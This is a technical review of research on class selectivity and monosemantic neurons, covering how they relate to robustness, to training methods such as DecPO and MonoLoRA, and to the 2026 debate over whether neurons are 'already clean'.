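Less selective networks also had higher dimensionality, meaning that it took more directions to account for 95% of the variance in a layer's activations. Leavitt and Morcos found these directions with principal component analysis, which ranks them by variance. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances from largest to smallest, the dimensionality is the smallest $k$ for which

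$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n} \ge 0.95$$

A layer with 64 units has a dimensionality of 1 if one direction accounts for 96% of the variance, and 61 if all directions account for equal amounts. The workshop version used a threshold of 90%.

Leavitt and Morcos subtracted each layer's activations for altered images from those for the clean ones, then counted the dimensions of the difference. Natural corruptions and attacks both caused higher-dimensional changes in less selective networks. In the early layers, attacks increased the dimensionality more than corruptions did. Leavitt and Morcos infer that attacks use the additional dimensions, including the ones that matter for classification.

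This comparison depends heavily on the choice of corruption. In the workshop version, Leavitt and Morcos used a single corruption for each dataset, and for Tiny ImageNetC it was increased brightness. Brightening adds nearly the same amount everywhere in every image, whereas PGD computes a separate pattern for each image, so PGD very likely causes a more varied change. Random noise would be a much fairer comparison because it also differs from image to image.

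The count also ignores the size of a change. A tiny disturbance spread evenly over 50 directions scores higher than a large one along a single direction, even if the large one is far more likely to alter the network's answer. Dimensionality may help explain vulnerability to attack, but these measurements don't show that higher dimensionality causes vulnerability. Showing that would require changing a network's dimensionality while keeping its selectivity fixed.

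### Does robustness training change selectivity?

Leavitt and Morcos also ran the experiment in reverse by making networks more robust and measuring what happened to selectivity. To improve robustness to natural corruptions, they used AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each picture. This lowered selectivity. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures, raised it. (The paper at one point calls AugMix a "worst-case" method, but this must be a slip, since its alterations aren't aimed at the network. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes it as a way to expose models to a wider range of corruptions.)

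Both changes match the direction the trade-off predicts. They are useful evidence because they don't depend on the selectivity penalty, which has side effects, but they don't show that AugMix works by lowering selectivity. One could test that by combining AugMix with a reward for selectivity just strong enough to hold SI at its usual level. If the network became as robust as with AugMix alone, the fall in selectivity would be a by-product. The adversarial training also used PGD with the same step size of 0.0001, so the networks may have trained on much smaller changes than the budget allowed.

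Robustness to corruption can also improve with little visible change in a network's representations. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned vision transformers on corrupted pictures and used a sparse autoencoder to compare each model's activations for clean and corrupted versions of the same picture. The similarity scores were nearly the same before and after fine-tuning, even though the models had become more robust. This measure doesn't use class labels, so selectivity could still have changed. But the result makes it less likely that better robustness to corruption requires a large reorganisation of the units, at least in pretrained transformers.

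### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No later study appears to have tested the robustness of networks trained with the selectivity penalty, against AutoAttack or anything else. Recent work on related properties supports the adversarial result more than the idea of a general trade-off.

The Jacobian finding fits well with what adversarial training does to gradients. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) found that adversarial training makes input gradients smaller and concentrates them in fewer pixels. This happened even when the changes to the training images were so small that clean accuracy barely changed, so a loss of accuracy isn't needed to explain it. By one measure, the concentration appeared when the attack limited the change to each pixel separately, as FGSM and PGD did in the selectivity study, but not when it limited the total size of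 the change.

Lower dimensionality also goes with robustness in larger networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studied the set of all images that a network recognises as a given class and found that, among models trained on ImageNet, this set had fewer dimensions in the more robust ones. The proposed reason is that a set with fewer dimensions lies further from a typical image, so an attack has to change the image more to reach it. These are dimensions of the space of images, though, whereas Leavitt and Morcos counted dimensions of a layer's activations.

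Superposition is another reason why distributed representations might be easier to attack. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) showed in synthetic settings that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks, because a change aimed at one feature also affects others. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarial training caused toy models to represent fewer features. This resembles the rise in selectivity under adversarial training. But a low SI doesn't imply superposition, since a constant shift lowers SI without adding features.

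The corresponding effect may be small in a full-sized transformer. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a standard model and an adversarially trained one. With the same number of active features, the reconstruction error was only 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained model.

Studies of sparsity are harder to compare, partly because the word covers several things. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, reduced images to a small set of features before classifying them. When each feature drew on only a few pixels, accuracy fell more slowly under attack. Most other recent studies use pruning, which removes weights from the network. According to *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025), very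 heavily pruned networks become more vulnerable to attack. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, say that heavy pruning often reduces robustness to natural corruptions too, and developed a training method that counteracts this.

Pruning can also improve accuracy on unfamiliar image styles and resistance to adversarial attacks at the same time. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removed the 80% of a network's weights that were most responsive to differences between visual styles, such as photographs and sketches. This was intended to improve accuracy on unfamiliar styles, but the pruned networks also withstood FGSM and PGD attacks better at almost every attack strength. None of the pruning results directly contradicts Leavitt and Morcos, because a network with few weights can still have unselective units. But the results make it risky to extend the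 selectivity finding to sparse networks in general.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against a general trade-off between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural corruption. It tested five adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 51.6% to 56.2%, while accuracy on naturally corrupted pictures stayed between 75.9% and 76.7%. The method that did best against AutoAttack also had the highest average on corrupted pictures, though the differences in that average were within run-to-run variation. All five networks had adversarial training, so the results don't show what a network loses by having it instead of ordinary training. But once a network has had it, further gains against attacks needn't reduce robustness to blur and noise.

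## Does discouraging single-meaning neurons help or harm language models?

Language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) instead of sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes. Their neurons can respond to anything that helps with prediction, such as French text or Python code. Researchers therefore study the monosemanticity of these neurons instead of their class selectivity. A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones.

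The advice on training is contradictory. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, recommend inhibiting monosemantic neurons, because they suspect that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer of them. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, recommend encouraging them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, report that monosemantic features make models more robust to noise. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* contrasts the first two papers and calls the question unsettled. The papers disagree partly because they measure different things.

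### What counts as one meaning?

The number of meanings a neuron has depends on which concepts researchers choose. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the concept is "mammal" and two if the concepts are species. Labelling text for thousands of concepts is also slow, so each paper uses a proxy instead.

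| Measure | Used by | A high score means | Main difference from SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic Scale | Wang and colleagues | The neuron's activation on this input is far from its average | Needs no labels, and scores a neuron on one input at a time |
| Input-weight size times bias | Yan and colleagues | The weights suggest that few features share the neuron | Ignores activations |
| Feature decorrelation | Yan and colleagues | Different inputs produce dissimilar activations | Describes a whole layer |
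| Semantic consistency | Zhang and colleagues | Most pictures that activate the unit belong to one class | Ignores how strongly the unit responds |
| Vocabulary kurtosis | *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* | The neuron's output is closely tied to a few tokens | Concerns what the neuron promotes, not what activates it |

Semantic consistency is nearly the same as precision, except that it counts every picture that activates the unit instead of the top 100 or so. The Monosemantic Scale is further from anything used on image classifiers:

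$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z-\bar{z})^2}{S^2}$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's activation on the current input, and $\bar{z}$ and $S^2$ are its mean and variance over earlier inputs. The score avoids one of SI's weaknesses because adding a constant to all the activations doesn't change it. But it measures how unusual an activation is, not what the activation means. If a neuron outputs 1 on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 otherwise, its score when active is $(1-p)/p$, or 99 for a neuron that is active on 1% of inputs. The score is 99 whether those inputs are all French or half French and half about chess. Averaged over all inputs, the score is about 1 for every neuron, so it can identify unusual activations but can't rank neurons without labels.

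### Inhibiting monosemantic neurons

For each input, Wang and colleagues find the neuron with the highest score in a layer and replace its activation with its mean. Later layers then have to work without that neuron's signal. The harder part is getting the earlier layers to activate the neuron less, which they do with

$$z' = -z + (\bar{z} + z)_{\text{fixed}}$$

The subscript marks a number that the training algorithm treats as a constant. Suppose a neuron's mean activation is 1 and its activation $z$ for cats is 7. Later layers receive $z'$ = −7 + 8 = 1, where 8 is the constant. Losing the cat signal raises the loss, so training pushes $z'$ up. Because $z$ enters with a minus sign, this lowers $z$, for example from 7 to 6.

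Two simpler versions served as controls. One passes on a constant 1, which blocks the gradient, so training doesn't push $z$ down. The other passes on $z - 6$, with the 6 fixed. This also gives 1 when $z$ is 7, but training then raises $z$ to 8.

Wang and colleagues mostly applied the method while fine-tuning pretrained models. They used BERT, a language model from 2018, on a standard set of language tasks called GLUE, and three sizes of Swin, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. The "tuned" column shows results for the best of 25 combinations of strength and number of neurons.

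| Model | Ordinary | Constant | Gradient not reversed | Gradient reversed | Reversed and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, GLUE average | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Swin, 28 million parameters | 80.9 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| Swin, 50 million parameters | 83.2 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| Swin, 88 million parameters | 85.1 | 84.6 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

The image results barely differ from the controls. In a third test, forecasting rainfall from radar images, the method reduced one measure of error by 0.02%, or about 0.5% after tuning. The BERT gain is larger, but more than three quarters of it came from two tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. The score on a paraphrase task fell by 1.3 points. The ordinary BERT scores come from the original BERT paper, not from a new run. Significance tests on the tuned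 version gave p-values of 0.02 for GLUE, 0.07 for ImageNet and 0.06 for rainfall, so only the GLUE result meets the usual 0.05 threshold.

It is also unclear how much monosemanticity the method removed, because Wang and colleagues don't report how monosemantic the finished models were. In the largest Swin model, a single training update with the method lowered the affected neurons' monosemanticity score by 0.013% on average, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training, while the controls raised it slightly. This supports the argument about the direction of the gradient.

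### Do larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons?

The case for inhibiting single-meaning neurons began with an observation about Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. Wang and colleagues switched off neurons that respond to French. The loss on French text rose in models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but it rose less in the larger ones. This is weak evidence that larger models are less monosemantic, because they may have more backup neurons for French. Even in the largest model, the damage was mostly confined to French.

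Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) ran a better test in *Learning Towards Emergence*. They sampled 1,000 neurons from each of six Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and used labelled text to find the feature on which each neuron scored highest. They then compared each neuron's scores on that feature with its scores on all the text. The gap was smaller in larger models, whether the features were natural languages, programming languages or sources of text.

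Yan and colleagues found no such trend with the measure based on weights. By that measure, Pythia-410M is more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, as Wang and colleagues would predict, but Pythia-1B is less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. Among OpenAI's GPT-2 models, the two larger ones score higher than the medium one. The measure comes from a toy model in which $n$ features that never occur together share a plane:

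$$b\,\lVert W \rVert = \frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\cos(2\pi/n)-1}$$

The left side is the neuron's bias times the size of its input weights. It falls from 0 for four features to −1 for six because a neuron needs a more negative bias to stay inactive when neighbouring features are active. Real neurons may not follow this formula, so the mixed results are stronger evidence that the measure is unreliable across models than that scale has no effect.

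The most informative study is *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026), because it separates two groups of neurons. It counted Rosetta neurons, which have close counterparts in other models, in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. Their number grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60%.

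In language models, the study measured selectivity by comparing each neuron's output weights with the weights for every token in the vocabulary, then calculating the excess kurtosis of these similarities. Excess kurtosis is high when a few similarities stand out and zero when they follow a bell curve. Its average rose with scale for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. In vision models, the study used GPT-5.4 to check whether the 20 pictures that activated each neuron most had one feature in common. The share of neurons that passed this check rose with scale among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest.

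Both sides can therefore be partly right. An average over randomly chosen neurons can fall even while selective neurons become more numerous and more selective, as in this made-up example:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Selective neurons | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Average score of selective neurons | 10 | 12 |
| Average score of the others | 1 | 1 |
| Average score of all neurons | 1.9 | 1.44 |

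If real models follow this pattern, the larger ones don't owe their performance to having got rid of monosemantic neurons.

The study also offers an explanation for the pattern. It treats a network with $N$ neurons as having a limited budget for representing features cleanly. Let $w_r$ be the importance of the feature ranked $r$, and $s_r$ how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. The network then solves

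$$\max \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that further cleaning of an already clean feature brings less and less benefit. If importance falls as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1, the number of cleanly isolated features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2 give the observed exponents. On this account, the most useful features are the ones that get their own neurons, so inhibiting those neurons should be costly.

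No one has tested that prediction. The study used existing models without changing their training. Its measures are also indirect. In a check, GPT-5.4's interpretation of a neuron correctly predicted which new pictures would activate it 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One family of vision models, DINOv3, didn't show the growth in Rosetta neurons, possibly because its training includes extra constraints on the internal activations.

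### Decorrelation and preference training

Yan and colleagues tested encouragement during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Their method, DecPO, minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right) + 0.0001\,\lVert zz^T - I\rVert_F^2$$

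The first term is ordinary DPO. $\pi(y_w)$ and $\pi(y_l)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred answer more than the frozen copy does, and β (a different quantity from the one in the scaling model) controls how sharply it falls. In the second term, $z$ holds the normalised activations in one layer, and the matrix $zz^T$ contains their similarities. The term is zero when the activations are uncorrelated.

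They fine-tuned three of Meta's Llama models, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each output met a set of criteria. The table shows the percentage that did, first with DPO and then with DecPO.

| Model | Toxicity | Reframing negative thoughts | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 → 56 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 11.1 → 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30 → 43 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 68 → 74 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56 → 57 | 78.3 → 84.2 | 13.3 → 17.8 |

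DecPO did better in all nine comparisons, and its gains were much larger than those from inhibition. But most of the sycophancy scores are multiples of 1/45, which suggests a test of about 45 questions. Doubling the score from 11.1% to 22.2% would mean only five more good answers, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning had already reached 20%. The results also depended heavily on which layer received the penalty, and the best layer differed between tasks.

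The bigger problem is that decorrelation isn't monosemanticity. Here are two ways for four neurons to represent four inputs:

| Input | One neuron per input | All neurons for every input |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| German | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
| Python | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Chess | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 |

In both columns, any two inputs have a similarity of zero, so the penalty is zero, even though every neuron in the first column has one meaning and no neuron in the second does. The second column is a rotation of the first, and rotation doesn't change the penalty. Concept whitening needs a separate rotation step for the same reason. The activations that Yan and colleagues penalised can be negative, as in the example.

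Yan and colleagues report that activations varied more across neurons after DecPO, which they take as a sign of sparser activity. But an L1 penalty, a standard way to make activations sparse, beat DPO in only five of the nine comparisons. Their other explanation, that the extra term limits overfitting, is more convincing. When one answer always wins, DPO can overfit because it can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two answers. The extra term may limit this by keeping the representations diverse. The benefit would then come from regularisation, as the Tiny ImageNet gain probably did.

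### Noisy labels and small datasets

Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with images. They trained ResNet-18 without labels by contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give two altered copies of the same picture similar outputs, and different pictures dissimilar ones. For a picture $x$, an altered copy $x^+$ and $M$ other pictures $x_i^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)}}$$

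The monosemantic version applies ReLU to the outputs $f$, so they can't be negative. Two pictures then have zero similarity only if no unit is active for both, which pushes the network to use different units for different kinds of picture. A second version leaves the network unchanged and passes its outputs through a sparse autoencoder.

They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on labels that were partly wrong. The table shows its accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

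| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | Non-negative features | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 48.1% | 45.9% |

With correct labels, monosemantic features had no advantage, and on CIFAR-100 the non-negative ones were 1.7 points worse. With 90% wrong labels, monosemantic features were 13.7 points better on ImageNet-100. They were also more robust to noise in the pictures. In a separate test, with the whole network fine-tuned on 10% of the labelled pictures, keeping the features non-negative raised accuracy by 3.9 points. It also lowered training accuracy, which is good evidence that the network overfit less.

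Single-meaning units may not be the cause of this benefit. Rotating the features mixes the meanings of the units, but a linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent makes the same predictions after a rotation, because its weights rotate too. In that setting, the benefit must come from how well the features separate the pictures, not from how they line up with units.

A toy model from the same paper shows how separation could matter. A single unit stores either one feature, $x_1$, or a mixture of two, $x_1 - x_2$. When the labels are correct, the mixture scores higher on a standard measure of how well a linear classifier can separate two classes, because it holds information about both features. But its score falls more as more labels are wrong, and once a quarter are wrong, the single feature does at least as well.

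These results seem to conflict with the finding that less class-selective networks handle blur and noise better. But Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity throughout the hidden layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed only the features that go into the classifier, where selective directions are useful anyway.

Their language-model test is smaller. It modifies LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns two small matrices, $A$ and $B$. LoRA computes $W_0x + ABx$, and their version, MonoLoRA, computes

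$$W_0x + \text{ReLU}(A\,\text{ReLU}(B\,\text{ReLU}(x)))$$

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on film reviews and, separately, on general instructions, then checked whether its answers became more harmful. After training on the reviews, MonoLoRA's average harm score was 3.5, compared with 7.9 for LoRA and 4.8 before fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the reviews was 2 points higher than LoRA's. After training on instructions, the harm scores were almost the same, at 6.0 and 6.1. The researchers measured how many activations were zero, but not how many meanings each neuron had. The last ReLU also prevents the added part from being negative, and this restriction alone might prevent some of the damage.

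### Newer work and the missing experiment

*Learning Towards Emergence* comes closest to the image-classifier experiment, because it inhibits neurons during pretraining instead of fine-tuning. Reversing the gradient relies on strong activations reflecting something the model has learned, which they don't at the start of training, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with something more like a penalty. They also inhibit every activation above a threshold, which is faster than ranking them all. To set the threshold, they use a "false killing rate", the share of inhibited activations that occurred on inputs without the neuron's main feature. They report that the method is effective on Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

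Other recent studies find monosemantic neurons in networks that weren't trained to have them. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict a number from data in 25 clusters, each with its own rule. The networks weren't given cluster labels. With ReLU, about 16% of the active neurons had weights aligned with a single cluster. Two thirds of those got more than half of their activation energy (mean squared activation, summed over clusters) from that cluster, compared with the 4% expected from an even spread. Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that, as clusters are added, such networks can need far fewer examples than methods that use one shared low-dimensional representation. This is a reason to expect that inhibiting monosemantic neurons would slow learning, at least on data of this kind.

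Architecture also affects how well single neurons identify concepts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) studied mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. In these models, a classifier that read one neuron often identified a concept almost as well as one that read many. Single-neuron classifiers did much worse in ordinary language models.

None of this work repeats the image-classifier experiment, which both lowered and raised selectivity and measured how much remained. A language-model version could start with a model as small as Pythia-70M and use easily obtained labels, such as each document's language. It would need a version of SI that allows negative activations, since many language models don't use ReLU. The most useful result would be a curve of prediction loss against the selectivity remaining after training.

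## If selective units are dispensable, can they still explain a network?

Researchers who explain networks by single neurons tend to rely on selective units because these are the easiest to label. If networks can do well without such units, those explanations may describe something incidental. Leavitt and Morcos make this argument in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) and propose tests for claims about neurons. The argument is convincing for claims about networks in general, but much weaker for claims about a particular network.

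### The argument against selective units

The argument has four steps, though Leavitt and Morcos leave the first one mostly implicit:

1. An explanation of a network should describe the things that its performance depends on.
2. Networks trained against class selectivity perform about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better.
3. Networks therefore don't need to learn class selectivity.
4. Studying the class selectivity of single neurons may therefore reveal little about how networks work.

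They call class selectivity a possible "red herring", and recommend studying properties that exist across many neurons instead.

They also list three assumptions that people easily make when they look at the pictures that activate a neuron most. The first is that these pictures are typical of what the neuron responds to. This is false for the butterfly unit in AlexNet, whose top pictures were nearly all butterflies but whose most common response to a butterfly was zero. The second is that the neuron handles a clearly separate part of the task, and the third is that it is representative of the whole network.

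Pictures generated to show what a neuron responds to can also mislead. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a neuron that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. A search for its ideal input might produce a plain grey square, which is the average of many noise pictures but looks like none of them.

### What a good hypothesis looks like

Leavitt and Morcos want claims about neurons to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible result would show each claim to be wrong. They illustrate this by improving one hypothesis in stages.

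| Strength | Hypothesis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | "Foundation" is too vague to test |
| Weak | If feature selectivity is important, networks should contain feature-selective neurons | Such neurons could exist without being important |
| Average | If feature selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy | It offers no rival explanation to compare |
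| Strong | Ablating a neuron selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to its selectivity. If networks rely more on combinations of neurons, ablating a combination selective for curves should do more damage | |

The strong version is an improvement because it predicts which pictures the network should do worse on and tests two explanations against each other. But the comparison is biased towards combinations, because a search over them can pick one that is almost identical to the best single neuron, and so should nearly always do at least as well. A fairer test would choose the neuron and the combination using one set of pictures, measure the damage on another, and count only a clear difference.

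Leavitt and Morcos also recommend measuring effects instead of relying on striking pictures, comparing those effects with a baseline, and checking that explanations help people. The baseline matters because a method can give plausible results whatever the network has learned. They cite work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a decision. Many methods produced nearly the same maps when researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones.

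Some later work includes the human tests they asked for. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) use psychophysical experiments, which measure human perception, to compare single neurons with features learned by methods such as sparse autoencoders. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that research on causes inside networks comes closer to the standard than earlier work did, and that its hypotheses are weakly to moderately falsifiable. It argues that a properly falsifiable claim also needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure.

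### Necessary for the task or used by the network?

The weak point in the argument is the move from the third step to the fourth. The penalty experiments show that another network can do the task with less selectivity, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has.

Suppose two networks, each with three hidden units, sort pictures into cats, dogs and trucks. Each unit in network A responds to one class, while each unit in network B responds equally to two.

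| Picture | Units in network A | Units in network B | Cat, dog and truck scores in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dog | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Truck | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Network A uses its units directly as scores. Network B calls its units $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ and computes

$$\text{cat} = \frac{u_1+u_2-u_3}{2}, \qquad \text{dog} = \frac{u_1+u_3-u_2}{2}, \qquad \text{truck} = \frac{u_2+u_3-u_1}{2}$$

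The two networks give identical answers, but every unit has an SI of 1 in A and 0.33 in B. Network B proves that the task doesn't require a cat unit. Yet "this unit detects cats" is still a correct explanation of part of network A, and ablation confirms its prediction. Without its first unit, A gives cats a score of zero for every class but still recognises dogs and trucks. Without its first unit, B still recognises trucks but can't tell cats or dogs from trucks.

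Each unit in Network B responds to two classes even though the network has as many units as classes, so a shortage of units isn't the reason. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the general point that neurons can respond to several things simply because the network's features don't line up with its neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos are right to worry that selectivity alone can't show whether a network uses a unit. We can build a third network by adding to network B a unit that responds only to cats but has a weight of zero in every score. The new unit has an SI of 1 and looks as selective as the cat unit in A, but removing it changes nothing. To find out whether a network uses a unit, one has to follow the unit's connections or intervene on it.

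Real networks probably contain some selective units that they rely on and others that they don't. Removing single units from the scene classifiers of Zhou and colleagues greatly reduced accuracy on particular classes, so those networks did rely on them. But if some selective units in earlier layers are remnants of early training, studying them may teach us more about how the network learned than about how it works now.

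How much the penalty results matter therefore depends on what someone wants to explain. Someone studying how networks recognise cats in general should look for what A and B share, which is a cat-selective direction in the hidden layer. But explaining why one deployed network made a mistake requires knowing how that network recognises cats, even if another could do it differently.

### Class selectivity and circuits

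The argument also covers less than it seems to, because the experiments lowered selectivity for classes. Leavitt and Morcos present them as a reason to doubt single-neuron explanations more broadly, and the hypothesis they improve is about features. Research on circuits, which traces how connected neurons carry out a computation, is mostly about features such as curves, wheels and poses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a claim that InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

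The selectivity penalty might or might not suppress a pose neuron, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a neuron that responds equally to eight of the ten classes has an SI of only 0.13. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a neuron that responds equally to 100 of them has an SI of 0.82, even though it doesn't detect any single class. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore little evidence about whether networks need broad feature detectors. An ImageNet penalty would penalize many of these detectors, but it would also penalize class detectors, so it couldn't show which kind the network can do without.

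Experiments can partly settle whether single neurons describe a network well, and their results vary. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network does than those based on principal components, and people found them harder to understand. This result supports Leavitt and Morcos.

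Evidence from language models gives more support to explaining a network through its neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer's computations can be described as sparsely using the hidden neurons of its MLPs (its fully connected blocks) as using the features of a sparse autoencoder. They then used these neurons to trace circuits. A sparse description has few parts, which makes it easier to study, but each part could still be hard to interpret.

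### Are neural networks "already clean"?

The interpretability of neurons became a subject of public dispute in October 2026. On October 15, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that researchers had wrongly given up on neurons. The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. It estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

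inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, explains that a neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current language models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so each has two poles. If a neuron is positive for text about boats and negative for text about tax, each pole has one job but the neuron has two. Counting poles therefore gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both have one job in only 81% of neurons, and those two jobs may be unrelated.

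#### What counts as one job

Cammarata accepts that neurons respond to things that look different. The essay mainly explains this by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related features during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, the features that share a neuron would instead be unrelated.

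The best-known example is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the common element is a V shape, though researchers had long treated the neuron as an arbitrary mixture. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. The essay, revised on October 30, says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

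Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

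The objection is a fair criticism of the 90% figure. An ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two things, so the claim that a neuron has "one main job" isn't falsifiable unless the description of that job also predicts something new. The V-shape account passes this test because it predicts responses to pool tables and round objects, which "cats and cars" doesn't. "Things related to do-it-yourself" would do worse, since nobody would guess from it that the neuron responds to any word containing "iy".

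Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on what counts as one thing and how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide and focuses more on why different things activate the same neuron.

Comparisons with older figures need similar care. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a new estimate for the same model of about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error of about four percentage points is too small to explain the difference, but both the tools and the standard may have changed. Mowshowitz points out that comparing 1.7% with 90% isn't like for like.

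#### Tests that don't depend on counting meanings

Goodfire's technical companion gives better evidence because it tests predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results don't check the 90% figure directly. They had AI agents write a description of each neuron and then tested the descriptions:

- A second AI model used the description to judge whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
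- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

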